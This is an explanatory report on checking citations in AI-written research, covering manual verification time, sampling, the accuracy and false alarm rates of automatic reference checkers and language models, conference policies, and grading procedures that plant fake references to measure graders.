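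Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether it exists. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts with PhD-level knowledge judged claims from AI-written research reports in their own specialities. They got only 60.8% right on a set of claims with known answers, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Their accuracy on ordinary citations could be higher, because the researchers had chosen important and risky claims, and the experts had to judge whether each claim was correct, which can take more than reading one cited source.

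### How long checking takes

Few studies have measured how long checking takes. The best figure comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), in which three people checked claims from AI answers against web pages. They made 5,856 judgements in 294 hours, or about three minutes each. For each judgement, they read the question and answer, looked through up to ten pages, and recorded the evidence and the passage that contained it.

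At that speed, a reviewer would need two hours for 40 references and five hours for 100. But the checkers already had the web pages, while a reviewer has to find each source and may need to search a long paper for the relevant passage. Confirming only that a source exists could be quicker, particularly when its DOI works and the details match, but nobody seems to have published a timing.

Difficult references take longer to check. Sixteen assistants spent about a month on Xu and colleagues' 2,530 flagged entries and checked each at least twice. That is at least 5,060 checks, or about 316 per person. If everyone had worked full time for 20 days, each check would have taken about half an hour. Xu and colleagues don't report the hours, so the real time could have been much shorter. The estimate also doesn't apply to a whole reference list, because it covers only entries that software had failed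 to match.

Janse van Rensburg writes that verifying 200 references in a doctoral thesis can take a supervisor "weeks or months", but doesn't report measuring it. The work would take ten hours at three minutes per reference, and 100 hours, or two and a half full working weeks, even at half an hour each. It would plausibly take months only if the supervisor fits it around other duties or reads many of the sources closely.

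Software can reduce the manual work by confirming the easy entries first. In lists of 30 to more than 100 references, Bienz and colleagues' tool typically left 5 to 10 for a person to check. At three minutes each, those would take 15 to 30 minutes.

### Choosing which references to check

A reviewer who can't check the whole list can start with the references that matter most. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) suggests that publishers prioritize citations that support central conclusions, numerical findings, choices of method, or claims with serious practical consequences. In a journal on digestive diseases, *Citation integrity in the AI era* would put citations about the timing of transplants or the choice of cancer treatment near the top. A fake citation could affect patients if it supports a claim like these, but may change nothing if it is only listed as background reading.

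Another approach is to check entries that look odd. Suppose a reviewer checks five of 40 references, one of which is fake. If the fake is three times as likely to be chosen as each genuine reference, the chance of checking it rises from 12.5% with random selection to 36%. The gain depends entirely on how well the reviewer can recognise suspicious entries.

Reviewers already check only some citations, but often choose them for other reasons. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), reviewers described checking citations when they had time or wanted to learn about the research. One said they wouldn't spend time checking whether the related work was reliable if it all seemed reasonable. That approach would miss plausible fakes. Looking up papers out of interest could work better, because a specialist may want to read an invented paper on exactly the right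 subject.

The references behind the main claims aren't always the ones that look odd, so a reviewer might check both groups and a few more entries at random. The random checks give some protection against fakes that look normal and support minor claims. They are also the only checks that can be used to estimate how common fakes are in the whole list. Finding one fake among the five oddest entries doesn't mean that 20% of the list is fabricated.

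### Pooling checks across many documents

Someone estimating how often a model or a group of authors fabricates references can check a random sample drawn from many documents. If the fabrication rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random references include no fakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 60 references and a rate of 4.9%, that chance is 5%, so finding no fakes in 60 puts the rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. For any sample with no fakes, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

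Lowering the upper limit on the fabrication rate to 1% would take about 300 clean checks, and lowering it to the 0.14% that İlter reports for published surveys would take more than 2,100. If one of the 60 references were fabricated, the upper limit would rise from 4.9% to 7.7%. If the checker recognised only 90% of fakes, the limit for 60 clean checks would be 5.4%.

The 60 references should come from many documents because fakes cluster. Suppose that in one in ten of a model's answers, half the references are fabricated, and the other answers contain no fabricated references. If the lists are equally long, 5% of all references are fake. A reviewer who checks one random reference from each of 60 answers would find no fakes only 4.6% of the time, but one who checks 20 references from each of three answers would find none about 73% of the time, because often none of the three answers would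 contain any.

To estimate the share of references that are fabricated, the checker should draw at random from the combined references of all the documents. Drawing one from each document instead would give references in short lists more weight than those in long ones. A low overall rate can't show that a particular document has no fabricated references. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 references would contain about ten fabricated ones, and they could all be in the same document.

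## How far can automatic reference checkers be trusted?

Automatic checkers can help a reviewer choose which references to look up, but their flags are wrong too often to be accepted without checking. In published tests, the best tools catch more than 95% of faulty references, but many of them also flag a large share of the genuine ones. Where fabricated references are rare, even a false alarm rate of 1% produces far more false flags than correct ones.

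### What a checker does

A checker usually starts with a PDF and works through up to five stages, each of which adds errors.

| Stage | What the software does | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Finds the reference list and splits it into entries | Loses spaces, skips entries or mistakes part of a table for a reference |
| Parse | Sorts each entry into authors, title, venue, year and identifier | Takes the wrong words for the title, so the search fails |
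| Look up | Searches databases for the work | Finds no record of a genuine work, or treats an unanswered query as a failed search |
| Compare | Measures how closely the entry matches the best record | Rejects a renamed preprint, or accepts a chimeric reference |
| Escalate | Passes unsettled entries to a web search, a language model or a person | Accepts a fake that appears online, or rejects a genuine work that is hard to find |

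Errors in the first two stages mostly cause false alarms, because a garbled title matches nothing. They can also hide fabricated citations if the software fails to read part of the reference list.

CiteVerifier, the software Xu and colleagues used in their audit, has several safeguards against such errors. It searches its own store of earlier results, then Google Scholar and a copy of the DBLP index, then the wider web. If these searches all fail, a language model parses the entry again and the search restarts. The cutoff of 90% title similarity allows a long title to differ by one or two words. Only 0.4% of the references in real papers scored at or below that cutoff, compared with 50.3% of those written by language models.

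Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references that CiteVerifier had accepted, looking for fakes it had missed, and found nothing wrong. But a sample of that size only shows that fewer than about 0.75% of accepted references are fake. Among 2.2 million references, there could still be up to about 16,000 missed fakes, whereas the audit confirmed 739 invalid references. The share of fakes that CiteVerifier catches is therefore still unknown.

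### How an audit reported 17% instead of 0.14%

İlter's audit of 50 survey papers shows how badly the early stages can go wrong. In the first version, from January 2026, İlter reported that 939 of 5,514 citations (17.0%) led to no identifiable work and interpreted them as widespread AI fabrication. After a reader asked how the 17.0% related to the paper's own breakdown of the failures, İlter investigated and found that the software had created most of the problem.

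That software read the citations from PDFs. When a PDF lost the space after a DOI, the software joined the DOI to the web address that followed and looked up the result. Of the 154 citations it had labelled as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had lost part of the DOI. The software extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained a third of the references.

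For the second version, from November 2026, İlter read the reference lists from the source files the authors had used to produce their PDFs. This recovered 9,281 references from all 50 papers and made it possible to trace the original 939.

| What the 939 "phantom" citations were | Number |
|---|---|
| References that the new software confirmed | 652 |
| Works with a faulty identifier, non-academic sources and entries the software couldn't check | 42 |
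| References that needed a manual review, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| Text with no matching reference, probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines | 208 |

The second audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 references the first audit had flagged, so the first audit's catch rate and precision were both zero. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first audit had extracted nothing.

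Even with cleaner extraction, the new software had trouble comparing references with real works. In the first pass, it classed eight of the 13 fakes as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. A second pass also compared authors and flagged 67 references as suspected chimeras. Only four of these were fabricated, and only two were among the nine chimeric references that İlter eventually identified. The software compared surnames only for a record's first three authors, so it can miss an entry that keeps the real authors and adds others. One reference to a paper about the CodeMixBench benchmark added authors in this way.

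The corrected rate could still be somewhat low. The first pass confirmed references by their titles, so it would have accepted a real title with invented authors. One researcher, with help from the AI model Claude, judged the 326 doubtful entries, and nobody independently checked those judgements. These weaknesses are still small compared with the errors that produced the 17.0%.

### Five tools on the same 104 references

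In July 2026, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr) compared five free tools on 104 references from three documents. Badalova and Mayr had verified every reference by hand and found 33 problematic. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
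|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% | 47% |

Four of the tools had almost the same precision, though they flagged very different numbers of references. RefChecker missed only one of the 33 problematic references but flagged half of the genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 problematic references. HalRef did no better than chance, since flagging all 104 references would have given a precision of 32%.

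These figures are catch rates for all "problematic" references, not just fabricated ones. The category also included references with wrong titles, authors, venues or identifiers, and inconsistencies about whether a work had been published. A tool would therefore get credit for flagging a real paper cited with the wrong venue.

The test is also small. With only 71 genuine references, RefChecker's actual false alarm rate on similar material could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 62%. The uncertainty is even greater because the references came from only three documents. One document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references.

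Some tools may also have been used under conditions they weren't built for. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the two-column format of ACL conferences. HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP, which lack most research in fields such as medicine and history. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a broader search of Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, but those databases also have gaps.

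This comparison did include genuine references, whereas *Hallucination Detector* used only fakes, 100 in all. Software that flagged every reference would have had a perfect catch rate on that test, so it couldn't measure precision.

### What happens when fakes are rare

A tool's precision depends on its catch rate *c*, its false alarm rate *f* and the share *p* of references that are fabricated:

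precision = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The next table applies RefChecker's results from the five-tool comparison to 10,000 references. The first column uses İlter's rate for published surveys. The second uses 28%, the rate at which three models without search invented references on neurocritical care. Because the test set was small and difficult, the numbers only illustrate how the rarity of invented references affects the results.

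| | 0.14% fabricated | 28% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 14 | 2,800 |
| Fakes flagged | 14 | 2,715 |
| Genuine references flagged | 5,063 | 3,651 |
| Precision | 0.3% | 43% |

In published surveys, a person would have to look up more than 370 flagged references to find one fake, while almost half of the flags in the raw model output would be correct.

For at least half of a checker's flags to be correct, its false alarm rate must be no higher than *cp*/(1 − *p*), where *c* is the share of fabricated references it catches and *p* is the share of all references that are fabricated. With RefChecker's catch rate, that limit is 38% if 28% of references are fabricated, but only 0.14% if 0.14% are. A tool that works well on chatbot answers can therefore produce mostly false alarms on journal articles.

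RefChecker probably does much better when a user counts only its most serious warnings. Russinovich and colleagues audited conference papers and usually found that fewer than 1% of references were "likely hallucinated", so the tool can't have wrongly given half of the genuine references that label. They ignored differences in venue or year, and repeated the check with a web search before calling a reference likely hallucinated. Russinovich notes in the tool's documentation that these deeper checks work only if the user connects a suitable language model.

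If RefChecker's false alarm rate were 1% and its catch rate stayed at 97%, about one in eight of the references it flagged in the published surveys would be fake.

CiteVerifier's results show how hard it is to do better on published papers. It wrongly flagged only about 0.08% of genuine references, but 29% of its 2,530 flags were for invalid references. That share falls to 24% if the 136 references that gave wrong details for real works are not counted as invalid.

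### How ICLR used a checker

The 2026 ICLR conference had people review what its software flagged before imposing any penalty. ICLR's program chairs, who run the selection of papers, explain that the software extracted the references from every submission and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. It had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references to papers in other languages whose titles the authors had translated into English.

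Area chairs examined the flagged references first. The program chairs then checked all of them by hand, and at least three people looked at each affected paper. If they confirmed that a reference was hallucinated, they rejected the paper without further review, but its authors could appeal. ICLR also counted references with "egregiously incorrect" details as hallucinated, so some confirmed cases may have been badly distorted citations to real works.

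The program chairs don't report how many references the software flagged, how many flags they upheld or how many appeals succeeded, so nobody can calculate the software's precision. The procedure protects authors from false alarms but can't find fakes the software missed, because people examined only the flagged references.

Running the software is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues report that one scan of a whole conference cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, checking ICLR's 19,525 submissions would cost about $780.

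False alarms can create a lot of manual work. If each submission had 53 references, the average in the NeurIPS papers that Stringhini and Blackburn checked, the conference would have about a million references to check. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false flags, and checking them once by hand, at three minutes each, would take more than 500 hours. At CiteVerifier's rate of 0.08%, it would take about 40 hours.

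### Why did models do worse than chance?

A chatbot is a poor substitute for a database search when checking whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid entries from the audit of published papers, one at a time, and asked whether each entry described a real publication. The average accuracy was 38%, with GPT-5 at 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 27%. Only Baidu's ERNIE scored above 50%, and it did so by rejecting all the invalid entries along with 44 of the 50 valid ones.

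Lack of knowledge can't explain these scores. A model that guessed would reject valid and invalid entries equally often, so it would get about half of them right no matter how many it rejected. These models rejected about 70% of the valid entries and only 46% of the invalid ones, so something made the valid entries look worse.

How the entries were selected may explain this. Xu and colleagues describe the entries as manually verified, and most of the valid references they had verified by hand were ones that CiteVerifier had failed to match. If the 50 valid entries came from that group, many would have had garbled titles or been hard to find. Some invalid entries may have looked normal, since the invalid category included well-known papers cited with the wrong title, such as the AugMix paper.

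The prompt may also have set a stricter standard than the labellers used, since it required the title, authors, year and venue to all be accurate. A model could reject a reference for giving the year of a preprint instead of the published version, even if the labeller had accepted the difference.

The models may not have searched properly either. Xu and colleagues switched on web search through a third-party service and acknowledge that this may not activate the developers' own search tools. That could explain scores near 50%, but not scores well below it. Answers in the wrong format could have lowered the scores if they counted as errors, but Claude Sonnet 4, which scored lowest, had followed the required format every time when the same researchers asked it to write references.

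The 38% figure is therefore weak evidence about how well models judge ordinary references. In later tests, most models did better than chance, but results varied widely with the material.

### Newer models and systems built around them

*CiteAudit* introduces a system that searches the web and scholarly databases for each reference, then has a model compare the reference with the results. The paper reports 96.6% accuracy on a set in which the researchers made fakes by altering real references, and 94.9% on references from actual manuscripts. The rates below are calculated from its published counts.

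| Checker | Altered references: catch rate | Altered references: false alarm rate | Manuscripts: catch rate | Manuscripts: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

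Accuracy makes these results look better than they are. Only 14% of the manuscript references were fake, so a tool that accepted every reference as real would have been 86% accurate. If 0.14% of references were fabricated, only about 2.5% of the references the CiteAudit system flagged would be fake, despite its 94.9% accuracy.

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the genuine references in the first set but almost half of those in the second. The genuine entries in the first set came from official bibliographic records, whereas those in the second came from manuscripts and had the usual inconsistencies. *CiteAudit* treats the two sets as similar because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both, but GPTZero's false alarm rate nearly tripled in the second. A test on clean references can therefore greatly understate how often a checker flags genuine references in manuscripts.

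It is also unclear how much the general models searched. When the researchers tried them through their web interfaces, the models didn't reliably search even when told to. A user who asks a chatbot to check a reference should therefore ask for a link to the page it found and open it.

Kim and colleagues tested models with and without lookups on their *HALLMARK* collection. Most of its fakes are altered versions of real references, and the main collection covers machine learning papers from 2021 to 2023. The table below shows some of the results, with the precision each would give if 2% of references were fabricated.

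| Checker | Looks references up? | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 77% | 23% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | Yes | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Giving a model access to databases raised its catch rate but didn't make its flags more reliable. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. If three databases each independently lacked a random 10% of genuine works, a model that flagged any missing record would wrongly flag 27% of genuine references, while one that required all three records to be missing would wrongly flag 0.1%. Real gaps overlap because obscure works are often missing from every database, but requiring agreement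 still reduces false flags.

The last system in the table is more cautious. It uses a conventional program, bibtex-updater, to settle the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to Claude, which can look them up. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the collection, so they regard its results as an upper limit. Even with this system, only about 4% of flagged references would actually be fabricated at a fabrication rate of 0.14%.

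Models also wrongly flag too many real papers that appeared after their training ended. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% on the main collection to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.7's rate barely changed, though the model may have seen some of those papers in training. Rewording the prompt could change a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The service behind a model can also change. Opus 4.7's false alarm rate on the same entries rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September.

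No published test appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026. They may well do better, but a low false alarm rate on one set of references wouldn't guarantee a low rate on another, as GPT-5.2's results show.

### Checks for links, repeated answers and legal support

Checking links is easier to automate than checking whole references. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which tests whether a page is live and whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. The models could use it to replace bad links before finishing an answer. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano did much worse because it kept generating links that had already failed the check.

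The tool couldn't classify 10 to 20% of the links, often because the website blocked automated visits or required payment. When the researchers tested 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked but accessible. A checker that treated them all as dead would mostly flag working pages.

Someone with access to a model can also repeat the request that produced a reference and see whether the same title comes back. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that only 16.5% of titles supplied by a single model matched a real record, compared with 87.4% of those supplied by two models and 95.6% of those supplied by three or more. Repeating the request to the same model had a similar effect. Repeating requests can help a user decide which references to check first, but genuine works that few models supply will look suspicious, and a model can repeat a mistake.

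Checking whether a source supports a claim remains harder. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect faulty citations in legal documents. When the researchers substituted a different case, every model caught at least 93% of the errors. When they kept the right case but changed the cited page, the models caught 37 to 61% in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs. The models often accepted a page because it discussed the same topic, even if it didn't support the point. Instructing them to rely more closely on the page's text raised the catch rate but also made them flag more valid citations.

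## What should expert graders of AI-written work do about sources?

Graders should score an AI-written answer only after someone has checked that its sources exist. Many recent evaluations don't require this. Their experts either compare whole reports without having to open the sources or check claims against excerpts that the AI system supplied. Software and a trained checker can confirm that sources exist, so that experts can focus on judging whether the sources support the claims. Organisers can also plant a few fabricated references to measure how many the graders catch.

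### What evaluations do now

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 benchmarks that score long research answers automatically and compare the scores with human judgements. In ten of them, a language model judges whether citations support the claims. In six, experts say which of two reports they prefer, and they can do this without opening any sources.

Hwang and colleagues also ran their own test with five experts. Reading and ranking three reports on a computer science question took 45 to 50 minutes, or about 15 minutes per report, which is too little time to look up dozens of references. In a 90-minute version, the experts also picked five to eight central claims in each report and compared them with evidence the report provided. If an AI system had invented both a source and an excerpt from it, an expert following these instructions could have marked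 the claim as supported. The benchmark's automatic scoring also gives half credit for some citations when only the source's title is available, so a plausible invented title could earn points.

Annotators for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compare each sentence of a report with the plan, notes and list of web links that AI agents produced while writing it. This helps trace where a mistake entered the report. But an annotator could approve a sentence that matches a note even if the note misrepresents its source.

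Other evaluations are useful, but a high score on them is no evidence that a report's sources are real. In *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a language model checked reports against 44,102 points taken from Wikipedia, and the best of 16 research agents, Claude Opus 5, reached 57% coverage. An agent that invented every reference would get the same score if its text made the same points. For *ReportLogic* (2026), three annotators compared the logical quality of each pair of reports, at about $28 per comparison.

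Wu, Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup for *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024). The tool downloads the pages that a medical answer links to and has GPT-4 judge whether they support each statement. They put 1,200 questions to five models. For GPT-4 with web search, 99% of links worked and 69% of statements had support from at least one cited page, but only 54% of answers had support for every statement. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still useful. *Nature Communications* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*.

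Three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources to check GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors 88.0% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors agreed with one another. The software had already downloaded the sources, so the doctors didn't have to find them.

| Study | Task for the human graders | Access to sources | Average agreement between graders |
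|---|---|---|---|
| Seifi and Seyfi | Score each reference for accuracy | Graders looked up every reference | 95.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Decide whether a source supports a statement | Software supplied the text | 85.2% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Rank whole reports | Graders didn't have to open sources | 55.0% |

The graders agreed most on whether references were accurate and least on which report was better. Part of the gap arises because Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other didn't. Giving half credit for those cases would raise agreement on which report was better to 82.9%. Still, an overall preference is a poor substitute for checking references, which two people can do with almost the same result.

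### Check sources before scoring quality

A grading procedure could have five steps:

1. Software looks up every reference. A trained checker settles the entries it can't confirm and rechecks a random sample of those it did.
2. A second checker repeats the manual lookups without seeing the first checker's results.
3. An expert reads the relevant passages and judges whether they support the answer's main claims.
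4. The expert scores the quality of the answer.
5. The organisers report fabricated references separately from the quality score.

Source checking should come before scoring because citations can make an answer more convincing even when they are irrelevant or invented. Experts who have given a well-referenced answer high marks may be reluctant to lower them. But learning about one fake citation first may make them too harsh on the rest of the answer. Organisers could measure this effect by having some graders score the answer before they see the results of the source check and others afterwards.

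Telling graders to watch for fabricated sources is unlikely to be enough. NeurIPS instructed its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, according to a board statement quoted in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026). It still accepted more than 50 papers with fabricated references.

Checking that a source exists takes patience more than subject knowledge, so it is a poor use of an expert's time. The experts who worked on *DeepFact* earned about $30 an hour, so having one look up 40 references at three minutes each would cost $60. If software checked the references first, a trained checker would mainly need to look up the few it couldn't confirm. The software has to search for titles as well as test identifiers, because in Seifi and Seyfi's study, 46 of the 85 fabricated references had no identifier and three had one that resolved.

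Expertise matters when graders judge whether a source supports a claim. Hwang and colleagues compared experts' and a language model's ratings of whether sources fully supported the claims. The experts and the model agreed in 63% of comparisons when the experts chose questions close to their field, but in only 53% when the experts had written the questions about their own research. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well expect more of a supporting source. These percentages come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

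Experts also seem to do better when they have the evidence in front of them. In *DeepFact*, their accuracy on claims with known answers rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over three rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers. No group repeated the work without AI help, so part of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again.

In the first of these rounds, experts who had been wrong when the AI checker was right switched to the correct verdict 80% of the time. But experts who had been right when the checker was wrong switched to the wrong verdict about one time in six. Experts should therefore record their own judgement before they see the checker's, and change it only if they can point to a passage that justifies the change.

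### Use two raters and fixed outcomes

When graders group fabricated sources with other bad citations, the fabrication rate can be impossible to recover. Dhaimade and Henderson (2026), in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, tested models on a dental exam and had one evaluator check the citations. Their worst category, "critically wrong", covers fabricated, inaccessible and unrelated sources, so a reader can't tell how many were invented.

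Two reviewers for *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, instead recorded separately whether each source was real and whether it contained the information. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds a third question, whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose. A real paper may support a claim but be out of date or cover the wrong patients. Graders could use these outcomes:

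| Question | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Confirmed; exists, with errors; fabricated; not found; not checked |
| Does it support the claim? | Fully; partly; not at all; contradicts it; text unavailable |
| Is it adequate for the purpose? | Yes; no, with the expert's reason |

The outcomes for support are similar to those in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports. It also gives the model that checks citations two useful rules: failing to obtain a source doesn't count as a contradiction, and evidence from other sources doesn't count as support for the citation. If a claim is true but the cited paper doesn't support it, the grader should record both facts.

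Two raters make it possible to see whether the categories work. Seifi and Seyfi's experts practised on a shared exercise, scored 300 references independently on a fixed scale and settled their differences by discussion. They had agreed on 286 references, with a kappa of 0.91. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

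A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts found an error in 55% of the references. Two people who each labelled 55% of references inaccurate at random would agree 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). With observed agreement of 95.3%, kappa is (0.953 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.91. This suggests that the published figure describes agreement on whether a reference had any error, not specifically on whether it was fabricated.

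Kappa also depends on how common each outcome is. In the *Lancet* audit, *Fabricated citations*, three reviewers checked 500 of the software's results and reached a kappa of only 0.71. *Fabricated citations* describes this as agreement "in about seven of every ten cases", but kappa isn't a percentage of cases. The reviewers found that the software's precision was 91%. If each reviewer labelled about 91% of the entries as fabricated, they would agree on 84% by chance, and a kappa of 0.71 would mean they agreed on about 95%. That is roughly the same as in Seifi and Seyfi's study.

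When fakes are rare, two graders can agree on most references and still have a low kappa. Suppose each flags two of 100 references, with none in common. They agree on 96% of the references, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Organisers should therefore publish the full table of both graders' decisions along with any single measure of agreement.

A second rater helps less with judging whether a source supports a claim. For *How Are Citations Wrong?*, two annotators sorted citations by how they misrepresented their sources. Their kappa was 0.763 on one set of only 15 citations. *DeepFact* found that second annotators from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the answers more accurate. If a second expert is available, the two should work without seeing each other's verdicts, though a second expert who doesn't know the subject may add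 little.

### Report fabrication separately

A good answer can have bad sources. Dhaimade and Henderson found no relationship between whether a model's citations were valid and whether it answered the exam question correctly. In Rao and colleagues' tests, the agent with the highest share of invented links also had one of the top quality scores. If citations count for a tenth of an overall score, a model that invents half its references might lose only five points out of 100, and a reader who saw only the total wouldn't know why it lost them.

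A separate fabrication rate can also mislead if it measures only whether sources exist. A reviewer of *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, a comparison of six medical AI research systems, objected that the paper didn't test whether replacement references were relevant to the claims. A system could get a perfect result by replacing every fake with a real but irrelevant paper. The report should therefore give the fabrication rate alongside the share of supported claims.

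### Why graders need to practise on fakes

Organisers often train graders on sample documents, but samples of human work contain almost no fabricated references. In early 2026, one in 277 biomedical papers in the *Lancet* audit had a fabricated reference, so a practice set of 20 such papers would have only a 7% chance of including one. Even then, graders couldn't learn from missing it unless someone had found and labelled it.

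Graders who train on work with few fake references may conclude that looking up references is a waste of time, then grade AI answers where fakes can be far more common. Their practice set should include AI-written answers with confirmed fakes, as well as genuine references that look suspicious, such as theses and papers with translated titles, so that graders don't learn to flag everything unfamiliar.

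Seeding extends this practice into real grading. An organiser takes answers whose references checkers have already verified, replaces a few of those references with fabricated ones and mixes these answers with the others. The organiser should add the fakes before the software runs, so that the results cover the whole procedure, and should record who or what caught each one. The organiser could also send a few seeded answers straight to the experts to see what they catch without help.

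*DeepFact* comes closest to this. A quarter of the claims its experts checked were hidden tests, and four-fifths of the tests contained a planted error. Hallucinated references were among the error types. But the published accuracy combines all the tests, so it doesn't give a catch rate for invented references.

Suppose a grader checks answers containing 20 planted fakes and 380 genuine references, and catches 15 of the fakes. The catch rate is 75%, but with so few fakes the true rate is uncertain. For a measured rate *p* from *n* fakes, a standard method called the Wilson interval gives this 95% range:

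(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

The range is about 53% to 89% for a grader who caught 15 of 20 fakes, and 39% to 78% for one who caught 12. These ranges overlap so much that the organiser shouldn't conclude that the first grader is better. Pooling results across a panel narrows the range. If five graders together caught 75 of 100 fakes, it would be 66% to 82%, or slightly wider if catch rates varied a lot between documents or graders.

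False alarms need the same treatment. If the first grader wrongly flagged four of the 380 genuine references, the false alarm rate would be 1.1%, with a range of 0.4% to 2.7%.

Organisers can also use the catch rate to estimate how many unplanted fakes the grader missed. If the grader found six, the best estimate of the total would be 6 / 0.75, or eight. The range for the catch rate implies a total of about 7 to 11, and the role of chance in how many the grader caught widens that range further. The estimate assumes that the planted fakes were as hard to spot as the model's own, so organisers should base the planted ones on fakes that models have produced.

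Graders should get feedback after each batch. For each fake they missed, the organiser can show them the real record or the failed search. A grader who never looked up the reference may need a reminder or more time, while one who accepted a similar paper as a match needs practice comparing authors and titles.

### Cost, deception and stray fakes

Seeding takes time from other work, but planting an error takes less time than verifying a genuine claim. The *DeepFact* researchers only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error. Building the whole benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours, mostly because experts had to verify difficult claims. In the example above, the planted fakes are only 5% of the references, so most of the grader's work still goes into the evaluation. If each fake took ten minutes to write and check, 20 would take just over three hours.

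Some graders may resent secret tests. *DeepFact*'s experts knew about the hidden tests from the start. When the organisers later revealed the test claims and asked for a review, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers. A warning probably makes graders more careful, which would distort a one-off experiment but is an advantage if every round of grading includes planted fakes. Organisers who tie pay to the results should also count false alarms, or graders will have a reason to flag too much.

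The most serious objection to planting fake references is that they could spread beyond the grading exercise. Someone might publish the seeded answers as a dataset, or a grader might copy an interesting reference into a paper. Google Scholar already lists nonexistent works because real papers cite them. Organisers should seed only copies of answers, keep a list of every fake, tell graders which ones they saw, and search for all of them before releasing any data. They should also leave the seeded copies out of the model's score, since the model didn't invent those references.

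### How heavily should one fake count?

Conferences disagree about what to conclude about the rest of a paper when a reference is fabricated. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI models, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference, in which case the research could be sound.

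In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica replies that conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, and tolerating fakes would tempt them to skip more of the checking. Jessica accepts that honest mistakes happen. Just before a deadline, a friend asked a model to reformat a list of correct citations, and the model added a nonexistent paper with the friend listed as one of its authors. Jessica still thinks that authors who use models this way must allow time to check the result.

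The chairs of ACL took the stricter view when they rejected more than 100 already accepted papers. They argued that a fabricated citation compromises the whole document and can spread false references through the literature, whether a person or a model invented it. The conference later decided that authors could resubmit the affected papers only through the normal process, so they lost their place that year. The preprint server arXiv has gone further with a ban that also affects an author's future papers.

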